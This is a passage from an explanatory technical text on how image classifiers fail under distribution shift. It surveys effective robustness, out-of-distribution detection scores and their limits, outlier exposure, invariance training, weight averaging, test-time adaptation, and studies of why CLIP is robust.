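Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most methods designed to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on unaltered photographs from new sources. Training on much larger and more varied datasets sometimes provided some, but the gains were small. In the best case, the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. The section on data and training covers the reasons for these gains.

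Robustness to synthetic corruptions also poorly predicted robustness on new photographs. Across the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. The correlation between effective robustness on adversarial alterations and on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

The tumour dataset in WILDS is the clearest exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored between about 50%, the level of random guessing, and 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and a model's accuracy at the training hospitals gave almost no indication of its accuracy at a new one.

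The line also fits poorly when random noise is added to CIFAR-10, explaining only 44% of the variation. The simple theory suggests why, since it assumes that the shift stretches the data equally in every direction relative to its original spread. Equal noise in every direction doesn't do this, because pictures vary a lot in some directions and little in others. The noise therefore hurts a classifier more if it relies on the directions with little variation. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the pictures, the line explained 93%.

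The way a test set is built can also make the relation between accuracy on it and accuracy on ImageNet nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering can make a test hard mainly for the models that existed when it was collected.

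A model pretrained on other data may follow a different line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did so on the camera-trap pictures, perhaps because ImageNet's photographs come from more varied viewpoints. Pretraining also makes effective robustness harder to interpret, since the "shifted" pictures may resemble something in the pretraining data.

A strong shortcut can reverse the relationship between ordinary scores and scores on changed inputs. In the cow-and-camel example, the classifier with the best ordinary score is the one that fails on reversed backgrounds. Zech and colleagues' X-ray networks showed a similar pattern. Those that could exploit the link between hospital and pneumonia scored higher than the balanced network on the training hospitals but lower in Indiana. These results don't clearly establish a reversal, because the ordinary test data changed along with the training data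 and the lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance.

### Changes that nobody listed

A classifier's results on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C can't be used to estimate how often it fails on other changes to a picture, because researchers chose the corruptions for being common, easy to program or known to cause trouble. Even if the corruptions were a random sample of all possible changes, passing all 15 would only show, with 95% confidence, that the classifier fails on at most 18% of such changes.

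Evidence that robustness to one kind of change carries over to another is mixed at best. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a study in which training on one kind of blur did not prepare networks for other kinds. Li, Klein and colleagues cite another study, which found that some training methods did well on ImageNet-C only because they used corruptions similar to those in the benchmark. Koh and colleagues mention a method that improved robustness on a standard picture dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite pictures.

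Developers can partly check for this by holding back some changes until the final test. Hendrycks and Dietterich made one extra corruption for each of their four families, so a developer can tune a network on those and test it on the other 15. But the test corruptions come from the same families, and success on a new kind of blur is weak evidence that a network will recognize an overturned bus. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests have the same limit, since a model that solved every shift they measured could still fail on others.

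## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers cannot test a classifier on every possible change, but they can add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to flag unfamiliar inputs before anyone uses the classifier's answer. The detector scores each input, and by convention a higher score means a more familiar input. It accepts inputs that score above a threshold and flags the rest. Developers usually set the threshold using ordinary (in-distribution) inputs, because they don't know what the unfamiliar ones will look like.

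### How researchers measure a detector

To test a detector, researchers mix pictures from the classifier's own test set with pictures from other datasets. One common measure is the false positive rate FPR@95, which is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. Another is AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC that Zech and colleagues reported for X-rays. Here it is the chance that a random ordinary input gets a higher score than a random OOD one.

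A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept many OOD inputs. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 2 for ordinary inputs and 0 for OOD inputs. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold of 0.355, which accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, also accepts 36% of OOD inputs. Neither the AUROC nor the 36% acceptance rate depends on how common OOD inputs are, so neither shows what share of the detector's alarms would be false in use.

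### Scores based on a classifier's outputs

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, also known as the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = max_k p_k

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this score on pictures, text and speech. Confidence can help detect OOD inputs even when it is badly calibrated, because it only has to be lower on them than on ordinary inputs. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, which makes no sense as a probability. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so the AUROC was 0.90.

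Detection was harder when the OOD inputs resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, detection had an AUROC of 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blogs, which are closer to newspapers in style. Still, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) described maximum softmax probability as a general-purpose baseline that remained hard to beat.

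Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, just as the weighted average in a fuzzy system discards the raw firing strengths. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed for this purpose, keeps that level. With o_k for the logit of class k, the energy is

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(o_k)

and the detector uses −E(x) as its score. For the picture with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, the exponentials add up to 13.1, so the score is log 13.1 = 2.57. If all three logits were 3 lower, the confidence would still be 0.69, but the energy-based score would fall to −0.43.

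Liu and colleagues show a similar case in a real network trained on CIFAR-10. Its confidence was 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the energy-based scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD datasets, replacing confidence with energy lowered the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 on average, and fell on two of the datasets.

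Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, but training does not control the overall level directly, because adding the same amount to all of an input's logits changes its energy without changing its loss. The score works to the extent that unfamiliar pictures happen to produce smaller logits, which fits the shrinking features that Kang and colleagues often observed. The score is misleading when an unfamiliar input produces larger logits. For the small ReLU network with logits max(0, x) and max(0, −x), the score is 1.3 at x = 1 and 50 at x = 50, so the distant input looks far more familiar.

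Another weakness of the energy is that it partly reflects which class an input resembles, because some classes receive larger logits than others on ordinary inputs. To try to correct this, *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, then combines the result with other signals.

### Scores based on features or several networks

Another approach is to measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, do this with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in units of how much the features normally vary. They first record the last hidden layer's features f(x) for every training picture. For each class c they compute the mean μ_c of these features, and for all classes together they compute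 a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around their class means. The score of a new picture is minus its squared distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3. A picture 3 units from the class mean has a squared distance of 9 if it differs along the first feature, but only 1 if it differs along the second, where differences that large are common. Unlike the energy-based score, this score falls when an input produces unusually large features.

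Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, using pictures of house numbers as the OOD inputs. Confidence accepted 68% of the house numbers at the usual threshold, and the distance score accepted 45%. Combining distances from several layers and slightly altering each picture to bring it closer to its nearest class reduced the distance score's rate to 4%. The alteration helped to separate ordinary pictures from OOD ones.

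House numbers look very different from animals and vehicles, so this was a fairly easy test. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that Mahalanobis distance is highly effective for such "far" OOD inputs but often fails for "near" ones, which resemble the known classes. The paper proposes relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to reduce the influence of features that do not help with detection.

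A detector can also treat disagreement within an ensemble, measured by its epistemic uncertainty, as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. More training data can make this method less effective. Li and colleagues tested it with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that averaged over a range of plausible weights for its last layer. As the training data grew, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

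### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns to describe pictures themselves instead of their labels, and it can give each picture a probability density, or likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that flagging pictures with a low likelihood, which seems the most direct way to find unfamiliar ones, can fail completely.

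A generative model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers, which it had never seen, than to CIFAR-10's test pictures. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely picture, the average was 2.39 for the house numbers and 3.46 for the test pictures. Over a picture's 3,072 dimensions, the difference comes to about 3,300 bits. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. Two other common types of generative model showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures.

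A much simpler density model can behave in the same way. Suppose every pixel value in the training pictures follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of the others, and the model has learned this exactly. If foreign pictures have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5, their values lie closer to the peak of the curve on average. Their log-density is higher by an average of 0.375 per value, or 1,152 over 3,072 values. A model of the less varied pictures would give the more varied ones a lower density, so the effect is not symmetric here either. Nalisnick and colleagues also trace the difference partly to the two datasets' means and variances, in a version of Glow simple enough to analyse.

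A more accurate density model need not fix the problem, and Li and colleagues show why with a one-dimensional example. Ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The density model is also a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean μ can take any value. It describes the ordinary inputs perfectly when μ = 0.

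With μ = 0, the score depends only on distance from 0, so the detector flags −3 as readily as 3, even though −3 is far more likely to be an ordinary input than an OOD one. Moving μ far below 0 makes the model describe the ordinary inputs very badly, but the model then ranks smaller values as more familiar, which is the best possible ranking here. The table gives the resulting AUROC and includes a case in which the OOD inputs are centred at −2 instead.

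| Mean of the density model | OOD inputs centred at 2 | OOD inputs centred at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exactly right) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Far below 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Far above 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The best score therefore depends on the other source, and the ordinary inputs contain no information about it. The exact density model is a reasonable compromise when that source is unknown, but it is not the best detector for either one.

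Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features. They fitted a density model to the features of an ImageNet network. As they gradually made the model less accurate, it assigned lower likelihood to ordinary pictures but got steadily better at detecting pictures from other classes. They also tested a modern diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Scoring pictures by how well the model removed added noise worked fairly well for photographs of plants and animals but failed badly for close-ups of textures, which the model often reconstructed accurately without having trained on them.

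Likelihood can also reflect differences that are irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is would rate any dog as about 100 times less likely than any cat, although neither should count as OOD. A model meant to detect other species should treat all dogs alike, but choosing the right level of detail requires some idea of what to detect.

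### Outlier exposure

If the best score depends on the unfamiliar inputs, an obvious step is to show the network some of them in training. Outlier exposure trains a classifier on its ordinary examples and on a collection of outliers, for which the target is an equal probability for every class. With K classes, the loss is

average over examples of [−log p_y(x)] + α × average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

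where y is the correct class of example x, x′ is an outlier, and α sets how much the outliers count. The second average is lowest when every class gets a probability of 1/K, so training lowers the network's confidence on the outliers.

Training with outliers can greatly improve results on standard tests. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network with outliers from a huge collection of small web pictures. With confidence as the score, the average FPR@95 over the six test datasets fell from 51% to 8.5%. They also trained a version directly to give ordinary pictures lower energy and outliers higher energy, and its average was 3.3%.

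*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that this energy training, carried out perfectly, is equivalent to training a classifier to separate the ordinary pictures from the outliers. The detector therefore learns what distinguishes those particular outliers. In the one-dimensional example, a detector trained with outliers centred at 2 would score smaller values as more familiar. Its AUROC would be 0.92 on new outliers centred at 2 but 0.08 on outliers centred at −2.

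Li and colleagues demonstrate this dependence with a network with an extra class for "none of these". They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network identified bottles and cans as belonging to neither known class, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at handling changes it should tolerate. In another test, Li and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without. Outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets of unfamiliar classes, though not on handwritten digits. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted pictures of the known classes, including those with added blur, noise and weather effects. Accuracy on ordinary pictures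 also fell.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, report similar accuracy on ordinary pictures after their training. They fine-tuned a finished network for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, while Li and colleagues trained with outliers for 100 epochs, which might explain part of the difference. With either method, testing only on ordinary pictures would not show the loss of accuracy on altered ones. A network trained to give low confidence to unusual inputs may also give low confidence to unusual pictures of familiar things, such as a dog in a raincoat.

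### The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that using a classifier trained only on ordinary data for OOD detection is a mistake that no better formula can repair. Their argument has five premises:

1. A detector should estimate whether an input came from a different source.
2. A classifier has a reason to learn only the features that separate its own classes.
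3. Inputs from another source can therefore have the same features as a known class, and no score computed from those features can then separate them.
4. Even when the features differ, the differences that matter depend on the other source, which the developer usually does not know.
5. Doubt about the label can be high for ordinary inputs and low for OOD ones.

Label uncertainty and distance between features are therefore at best proxies for what a detector should measure, and each is useful only when it is related to where the inputs came from.

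To show that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can have overlapping features, Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network classified the three known classes with 95% accuracy. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats'. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

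A classifier with only three classes can ignore far more than one with 1,000, so this example alone doesn't show how serious the problem is in larger networks. Li and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on ImageNet, using their features to train a linear classifier to tell ordinary pictures from OOD ones. Training on OOD pictures gave this classifier an unrealistic advantage, but it still could not separate the two groups completely on the harder datasets. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might have reduced it.

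The most helpful features also differed between OOD datasets. When the researchers used knowledge of the OOD pictures to select the most useful directions among the features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, selecting directions for one dataset could lower the AUROC on others, so a developer could not rely on one fixed selection.

Li and colleagues tested label uncertainty as a way to detect OOD inputs, using 14 ImageNet networks of several designs. Their three OOD datasets contained other kinds of object, textures, and plants and animals. Maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. Energy and two related scores also averaged above 60%, so all four scores accepted most of the OOD pictures on average. Detection was close to random for the "striped" texture class because the networks were as confident about stripes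 as about ordinary pictures.

The opposite error occurs with ImageNet photographs that show several objects, which are in-distribution but produce high uncertainty. Pictures from other classes produced similar uncertainty, so the AUROC for separating the two groups was only about 0.6.

Larger networks reduced the problem but did not remove it. The largest that Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on a vast collection of web pictures, had better features than the smaller ones. But on the hardest dataset, even the linear classifier with access to OOD pictures had an AUROC below 0.95, and the best ordinary detector did worse. Some networks improved suddenly because their pretraining data included the collection that the "unfamiliar" pictures came from.

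These experiments show that the errors are common and that some of them come from the features rather than the formula. The scores still have some use, since a detector with an FPR@95 of 66.5% flags about a third of OOD pictures, compared with 5% of ordinary ones.

### What ordinary data can teach a detector

Li and colleagues give reasons why particular detectors fail. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) use PAC (probably approximately correct) learning theory to ask whether any training method could succeed. Roughly, a task is learnable if some method is guaranteed, with high probability, to get as close as one likes to the lowest achievable error, given enough training examples. The guarantee must hold for every case in a stated range. They find a condition that any learnable version of OOD detection must satisfy, then use it to prove that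 detection is not learnable in several settings.

The one-dimensional example shows how this kind of failure can arise. Ordinary inputs are centred at 0, and the other source is centred at either 2 or −2. A method trained only on ordinary inputs gets the same data in both cases, so it must produce the same detector for both. If half of the inputs in use are OOD, the best detector for each case misclassifies 16% of inputs, but no single detector can get below about 22% in both cases. More ordinary data would not help, because it would not show which side of 0 the other source is on.

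If the two possible sources were centred at 20 and −20 instead, a detector that accepts everything between −10 and 10 would be almost perfect in both cases. The original example is difficult because ordinary and OOD inputs overlap. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* summarises the published theorems similarly, stating that detection is not learnable in general but can be if something is known about how OOD inputs relate to ordinary ones, or if the range of possible detectors is restricted.

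Fang and colleagues point out that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider those results too pessimistic for a technique that works reasonably well. They distinguish uniform learnability from a weaker, non-uniform kind, in which the number of examples needed may vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker definition, and they provide an algorithm for every learnable case. A developer would still have to decide whether a particular application meets the conditions, and ordinary data alone may not show whether it does.

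*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* builds on an earlier theorem about detectors that reduce each input to one score. The theorem shows that, under a mild condition, some different source always produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the ordinary data, so a detector can't distinguish the two by their scores. For example, if ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and the score depends only on the distance from 0, a source that produces only the positive half of the curve has the same distribution of scores. The theorem doesn't show how likely a system is to meet such a source.

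### Choosing a detector for a particular network

A detector only has to work for the inputs a system will receive, and benchmarks can help developers choose one. OpenOOD, a widely used collection of tests, made detectors easier to compare by running them on the same datasets. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that OpenOOD also showed that the best detector changes from one benchmark to another. The paper also describes a comparison of 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how their developers had trained them, in which no detector was best for every network.

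Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to find out what determines which detection method works best. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers (a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) on four sets of small pictures. They then grouped the OOD datasets by their distance from the training pictures, as measured with the vision-language model CLIP. A dataset's group could change with the training set, so house numbers counted as moderately unfamiliar for networks trained on CIFAR but very unfamiliar for those trained on another collection.

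In convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between the top class and the other classes were best at detecting out-of-distribution images close to the training data. Scores based on distances and directions among the features became more competitive as the images became less familiar. In vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an image's features lay outside the main directions found in training. Simple scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at detecting ordinary images that either type of network misclassified.

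They also tried to predict which detectors would work well for a new network without any OOD pictures. Their method uses eight measurements of the training features, such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean. They trained it on one convolutional design and used it to shortlist detectors for another. The average shortfall from each network's best detector was 55% to 80% smaller with the shortlists than with the strongest single detector used every time. However, these figures use the result of the best detector on each shortlist, and a developer without OOD pictures would not know which one that was.

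The comparison also helps explain why earlier results conflicted. Mahalanobis distance did well on CIFAR but was unstable on ImageNet, and later work found that rescaling the features solved much of the problem. A score's performance on one network is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on others.

### Models that accept class names

The premise that a classifier learns only what separates its own classes holds less well for vision-language models. A model such as CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names, so a user can give it the names "airplane", "cat" and "truck" without retraining it. Its training data probably included many captioned pictures of dogs, so its features can distinguish a dog from a cat even though "dog" is not on the list. A detector can flag a picture that matches none of the names well, or the user can add names of things the system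 should reject.

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, find that these models have changed the definition of OOD detection as well as its methods and benchmarks. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had no dogs in its training data, but CLIP did, so a dog is out-of-distribution for CLIP only because the user left it off the list. Good results on this task do not show that a model can detect inputs unlike its training data, such as images from a new kind of medical scanner. Adding names to reject also requires the user to anticipate what might appear, as choosing outliers for training does.

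Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat detection with large pretrained models as a separate category in *Out-of-Distribution Detection* for similar reasons. They divide these methods by whether the user supplies no example pictures, a few, or a full training set.

### Predicting errors instead of origin

Another reply to Li and colleagues is to reject their first premise and have the detector predict whether the classifier's answer will be wrong, whatever the source of the input. This aim often conflicts with detecting inputs from an unfamiliar source. If a classifier correctly labels a dog in a raincoat, a detector that flags the picture is right about its source but discards a correct answer. If the classifier mislabels a blurred picture from the ordinary test set, an error detector should flag it, but a source detector should accept it. Both should flag a fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier.

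Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error detection and OOD detection as separate tasks. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.93 for separating correct answers from errors on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. A later benchmark, FD-Shifts, combines the two tasks by counting mistakes on ordinary, altered and unfamiliar images as failures of the same system. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that simple scores often remain competitive on it. They also cite a study of medical images in which no score beat maximum softmax probability across all sources of failure, although feature-based scores did best on another medical benchmark.

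Some of the evidence against label uncertainty looks weaker if the aim is to predict errors. The ImageNet photographs with several objects are ordinary inputs, but a classifier is more likely to mislabel them, so flagging them can be useful. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Every score they tried accepted at least 95% of the examples from the SNLI dataset, which is no better than chance. But SNLI sets the same task using sentences from image captions, so the model may have answered many of the accepted examples correctly.

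Li and colleagues partly agree with this view, but write that many applications would benefit more from a classifier that keeps working on noisy pictures or pictures from a new hospital than from one that only flags them. The confident answers on striped textures are a problem under either aim. If stripes are not among the classes and the network's confidence is as high as it is on ordinary pictures, that confidence can't be used to detect the unfamiliar source or the error.

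The right response to an alarm can also depend on the kind of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* examined several detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The detectors had high AUROCs on the standard test, but their scores for different kinds of OOD picture overlapped heavily, so the scores were much less useful for telling a new class from an altered picture of a known one. The paper's own method adds noise to a picture, removes it with a diffusion model and compares the result with the original, using several measures of similarity at several noise levels. This gives a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the paper's tests, the method detected OOD inputs at least as well as leading detectors and could also identify the type of shift.

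## Reducing failures through data and training

An OOD detector can stop a system from acting on a bad answer, but it doesn't correct the answer. To get more right answers on unusual inputs, developers can train the system on more kinds of input, or they can try to make it learn a rule that also holds outside the training distribution. If a classifier fails on overturned buses, the first approach is to add pictures of overturned buses. The second is to get it to recognise a bus by its structure at any angle, which should also help with overturned fire trucks. Either approach could improve the score on overturned buses, so developers can only tell whether the system has learned the more general rule by testing it on kinds of input they did not add.

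### Altering the training pictures

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. A developer might crop, flip, blur or recolour each picture, assuming that a blurred picture of a cow should still be labelled "cow". Outlier exposure instead adds pictures that the classifier should not recognise.

Augmentation can also stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut. In the cow-and-camel example, the background matched the animal in 95% of the training pictures and the shape matched in 90%, so the best classifier followed the background when the two conflicted. Suppose the developer cuts out the animals in some of the pictures and pastes them onto grass or sand at random. The background matches in only half of the pasted pictures. Once these make up more than one in nine training pictures, the background matches in less than 90% of the training set, and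 the best classifier follows the shape. Accuracy on ordinary pictures falls from 95% to 90%, but it stays at 90% if the backgrounds reverse.

This works only if the pasted pictures look like the other pictures. If pasting leaves visible edges around the animal, a network could learn to ignore the background only when it sees those edges and still rely on it everywhere else.

Training on the repainted ImageNet pictures reduced ResNet-50's reliance on texture in the same way. But augmentation often helps only with the changes and objects it includes, as the earlier results on blur and unusual poses suggest.

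### Penalising cues that vary between places

Invariance methods try to find cues that work everywhere. They need training data from several environments, such as hospitals or cameras, and they favour cues that predict the label in the same way in each one. The plain alternative, as *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) describes it, is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which simply minimises the average loss over all the training environments. If R_e is a classifier's average loss in environment e, an invariance method instead minimises

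average of R_e over the environments + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. In invariant risk minimisation, the penalty is large if different environments would each be better served by a different final layer.

Suppose the cow and camel pictures come from two wildlife parks. The background matches the animal in 98% of one park's pictures and 88% of the other's, while the shape matches in 90% of both. Grass should then multiply the odds of "cow" by 49 in the first park but by only 7.3 in the second, while a cow-like shape should multiply them by 9 in both. A large enough penalty makes the classifier drop the background and use the shape. Under ERM, the classifier still follows the background, because it matches in 93% of the combined pictures and the shape matches in only 90%.

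The penalty makes a difference only when the environments differ enough, but not too much. If the background matched in 95% of one park's pictures and 75% of the other's, the combined figure would be 85%, and ERM would rely on the shape even without the penalty. If the background matched in 95% of both, the penalty would not discourage relying on it. The penalty likewise would not discourage relying on a chest tube that predicts a collapsed lung at every hospital.

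In practice, ERM has been hard to beat. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing among trained models. On this testbed, carefully implemented ERM achieved state-of-the-art results across all the datasets. Earlier comparisons had used inconsistent datasets, network designs and rules for choosing a model. The rule for choosing a model matters because the developer has to set λ without any pictures from the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without such a rule.

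The penalty may also do more harm than good. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) points out that error in a new environment depends on both the training error and the gap between the two, and suggests that invariance penalties often shrink the gap by raising the training error. In the original cow example, ignoring the background raises the training loss from 0.12 to 0.33. That increase is worthwhile if the backgrounds reverse, but not if the new environment resembles the training ones.

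The paper's remedy is to reduce the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training loss. This could help with underspecification, because the penalty can be used to choose among equally accurate models. It would not help in the cow example, because the classifier with the lowest training loss uses the background.

### Fine-tuning a robust model

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. It usually makes the model more accurate on that task's ordinary inputs but less robust to changes. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposes a simple remedy called WiSE-FT, which averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

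θ = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a pretrained linear classifier gives shape a weight of 4 and background a weight of 1, and fine-tuning changes these to 2 and 3. For a cow on grass, both versions put "cow" ahead by 5. For a cow on a beach, the pretrained version puts "cow" ahead by 3, but the fine-tuned one puts it behind by 1. Averaging the two sets of weights equally (α = 0.5) gives 3 and 2, which puts "cow" ahead by 5 on grass and by 1 on the beach.

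In WiSE-FT, one of the two averaged networks started from the other, and the paper found that accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between their weights. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks generally does not work, because deep networks are not linear. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, WiSE-FT improved accuracy on shifted data while keeping accuracy on ordinary data high. It produces a single network, so it takes no more computation to run. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses the same averaging to combine the varied answers a language model gives early in fine-tuning with its greater accuracy later on.

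WiSE-FT can only preserve robustness that the pretrained model already has.

### Adapting to new inputs after training

Test-time adaptation changes a model after deployment, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. One simple version updates the averages that the model uses to rescale its inputs or features. For example, the two classes A and B from earlier have means of −1 and 1, and a dividing line at 0 gives an accuracy of 84%. If a new sensor adds 3 to every reading, almost everything falls on B's side of the line, and accuracy drops to 51%. Subtracting the new average, 3, from every reading restores accuracy to 84%.

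The same correction does harm if the sensor is fine but the mix of classes has changed. Suppose 90% of the inputs now belong to B. The average reading is then 0.8, and subtracting it has the same effect as moving the dividing line to 0.8. The classifier now mislabels 42% of B's inputs, and its accuracy falls from 84% to 62%. It is impossible to tell from the average alone whether the sensor or the mix has changed.

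Another version adjusts the weights to make the model's outputs more confident. This can help if most of the model's preferred answers are right, but it also reinforces the wrong ones. If the backgrounds reverse in the cow example, shape and background conflict in 86% of the pictures, and in each of those the classifier gives a probability of 0.68 to the answer the background suggests. The quickest way to raise that confidence is to give the background more weight and the shape less.

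Adaptation is safer when the system can check its answers. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI tests shows a few worked examples of an unknown rule, so a program can check whether a candidate rule reproduces them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a contest based on these puzzles, describes the year's defining theme as the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to one puzzle using feedback. Some entries revised a network's weights this way and achieved competitive results with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining.

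### Why CLIP is robust

CLIP improved performance on photographs from new sources more than earlier training methods had. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but the CLIP models lost 6.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible reasons:

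- the number of training pictures
- the kinds of picture in the training set
- the use of captions in training
- the use of written class names in testing
- the contrastive loss, which rewards a network for matching each picture to its own caption rather than to other captions

Earlier results had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy without changing its effective robustness. This ruled out the number of images as the explanation for differences in effective robustness.

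To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 ImageNet training pictures back to Flickr and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained one network on the pictures with these captions and another on the same pictures with only the class labels, using the same design for processing pictures in both. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text half of OpenAI's already trained CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

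Fang and colleagues next removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP was known to be robust. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, teaching it to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted datasets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained with all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

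The last two explanations also failed. Contrastive losses gave little or no effective robustness to networks trained on ImageNet. Some wordings of the class names raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only by lowering its accuracy. Mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect.

The remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness is the kinds of picture in its training set. Captions still helped indirectly, because they let OpenAI use a much more varied collection of pictures than anyone could have labelled by hand. Captions might also matter more in larger models, since the set of captioned ImageNet pictures was small and the best model trained on their original captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. Later work suggests that rich captions do help. Fang and colleagues did not identify which property of the pictures made CLIP robust. CLIP might have learned more general features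 from varied pictures, or it might simply have trained on pictures like those in the tests.

### Removing similar pictures

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility using the LAION web collection. One test set, ImageNet-Sketch, consists of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes. About 3.1% of the sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates there, but only 35% of those with no similar picture.

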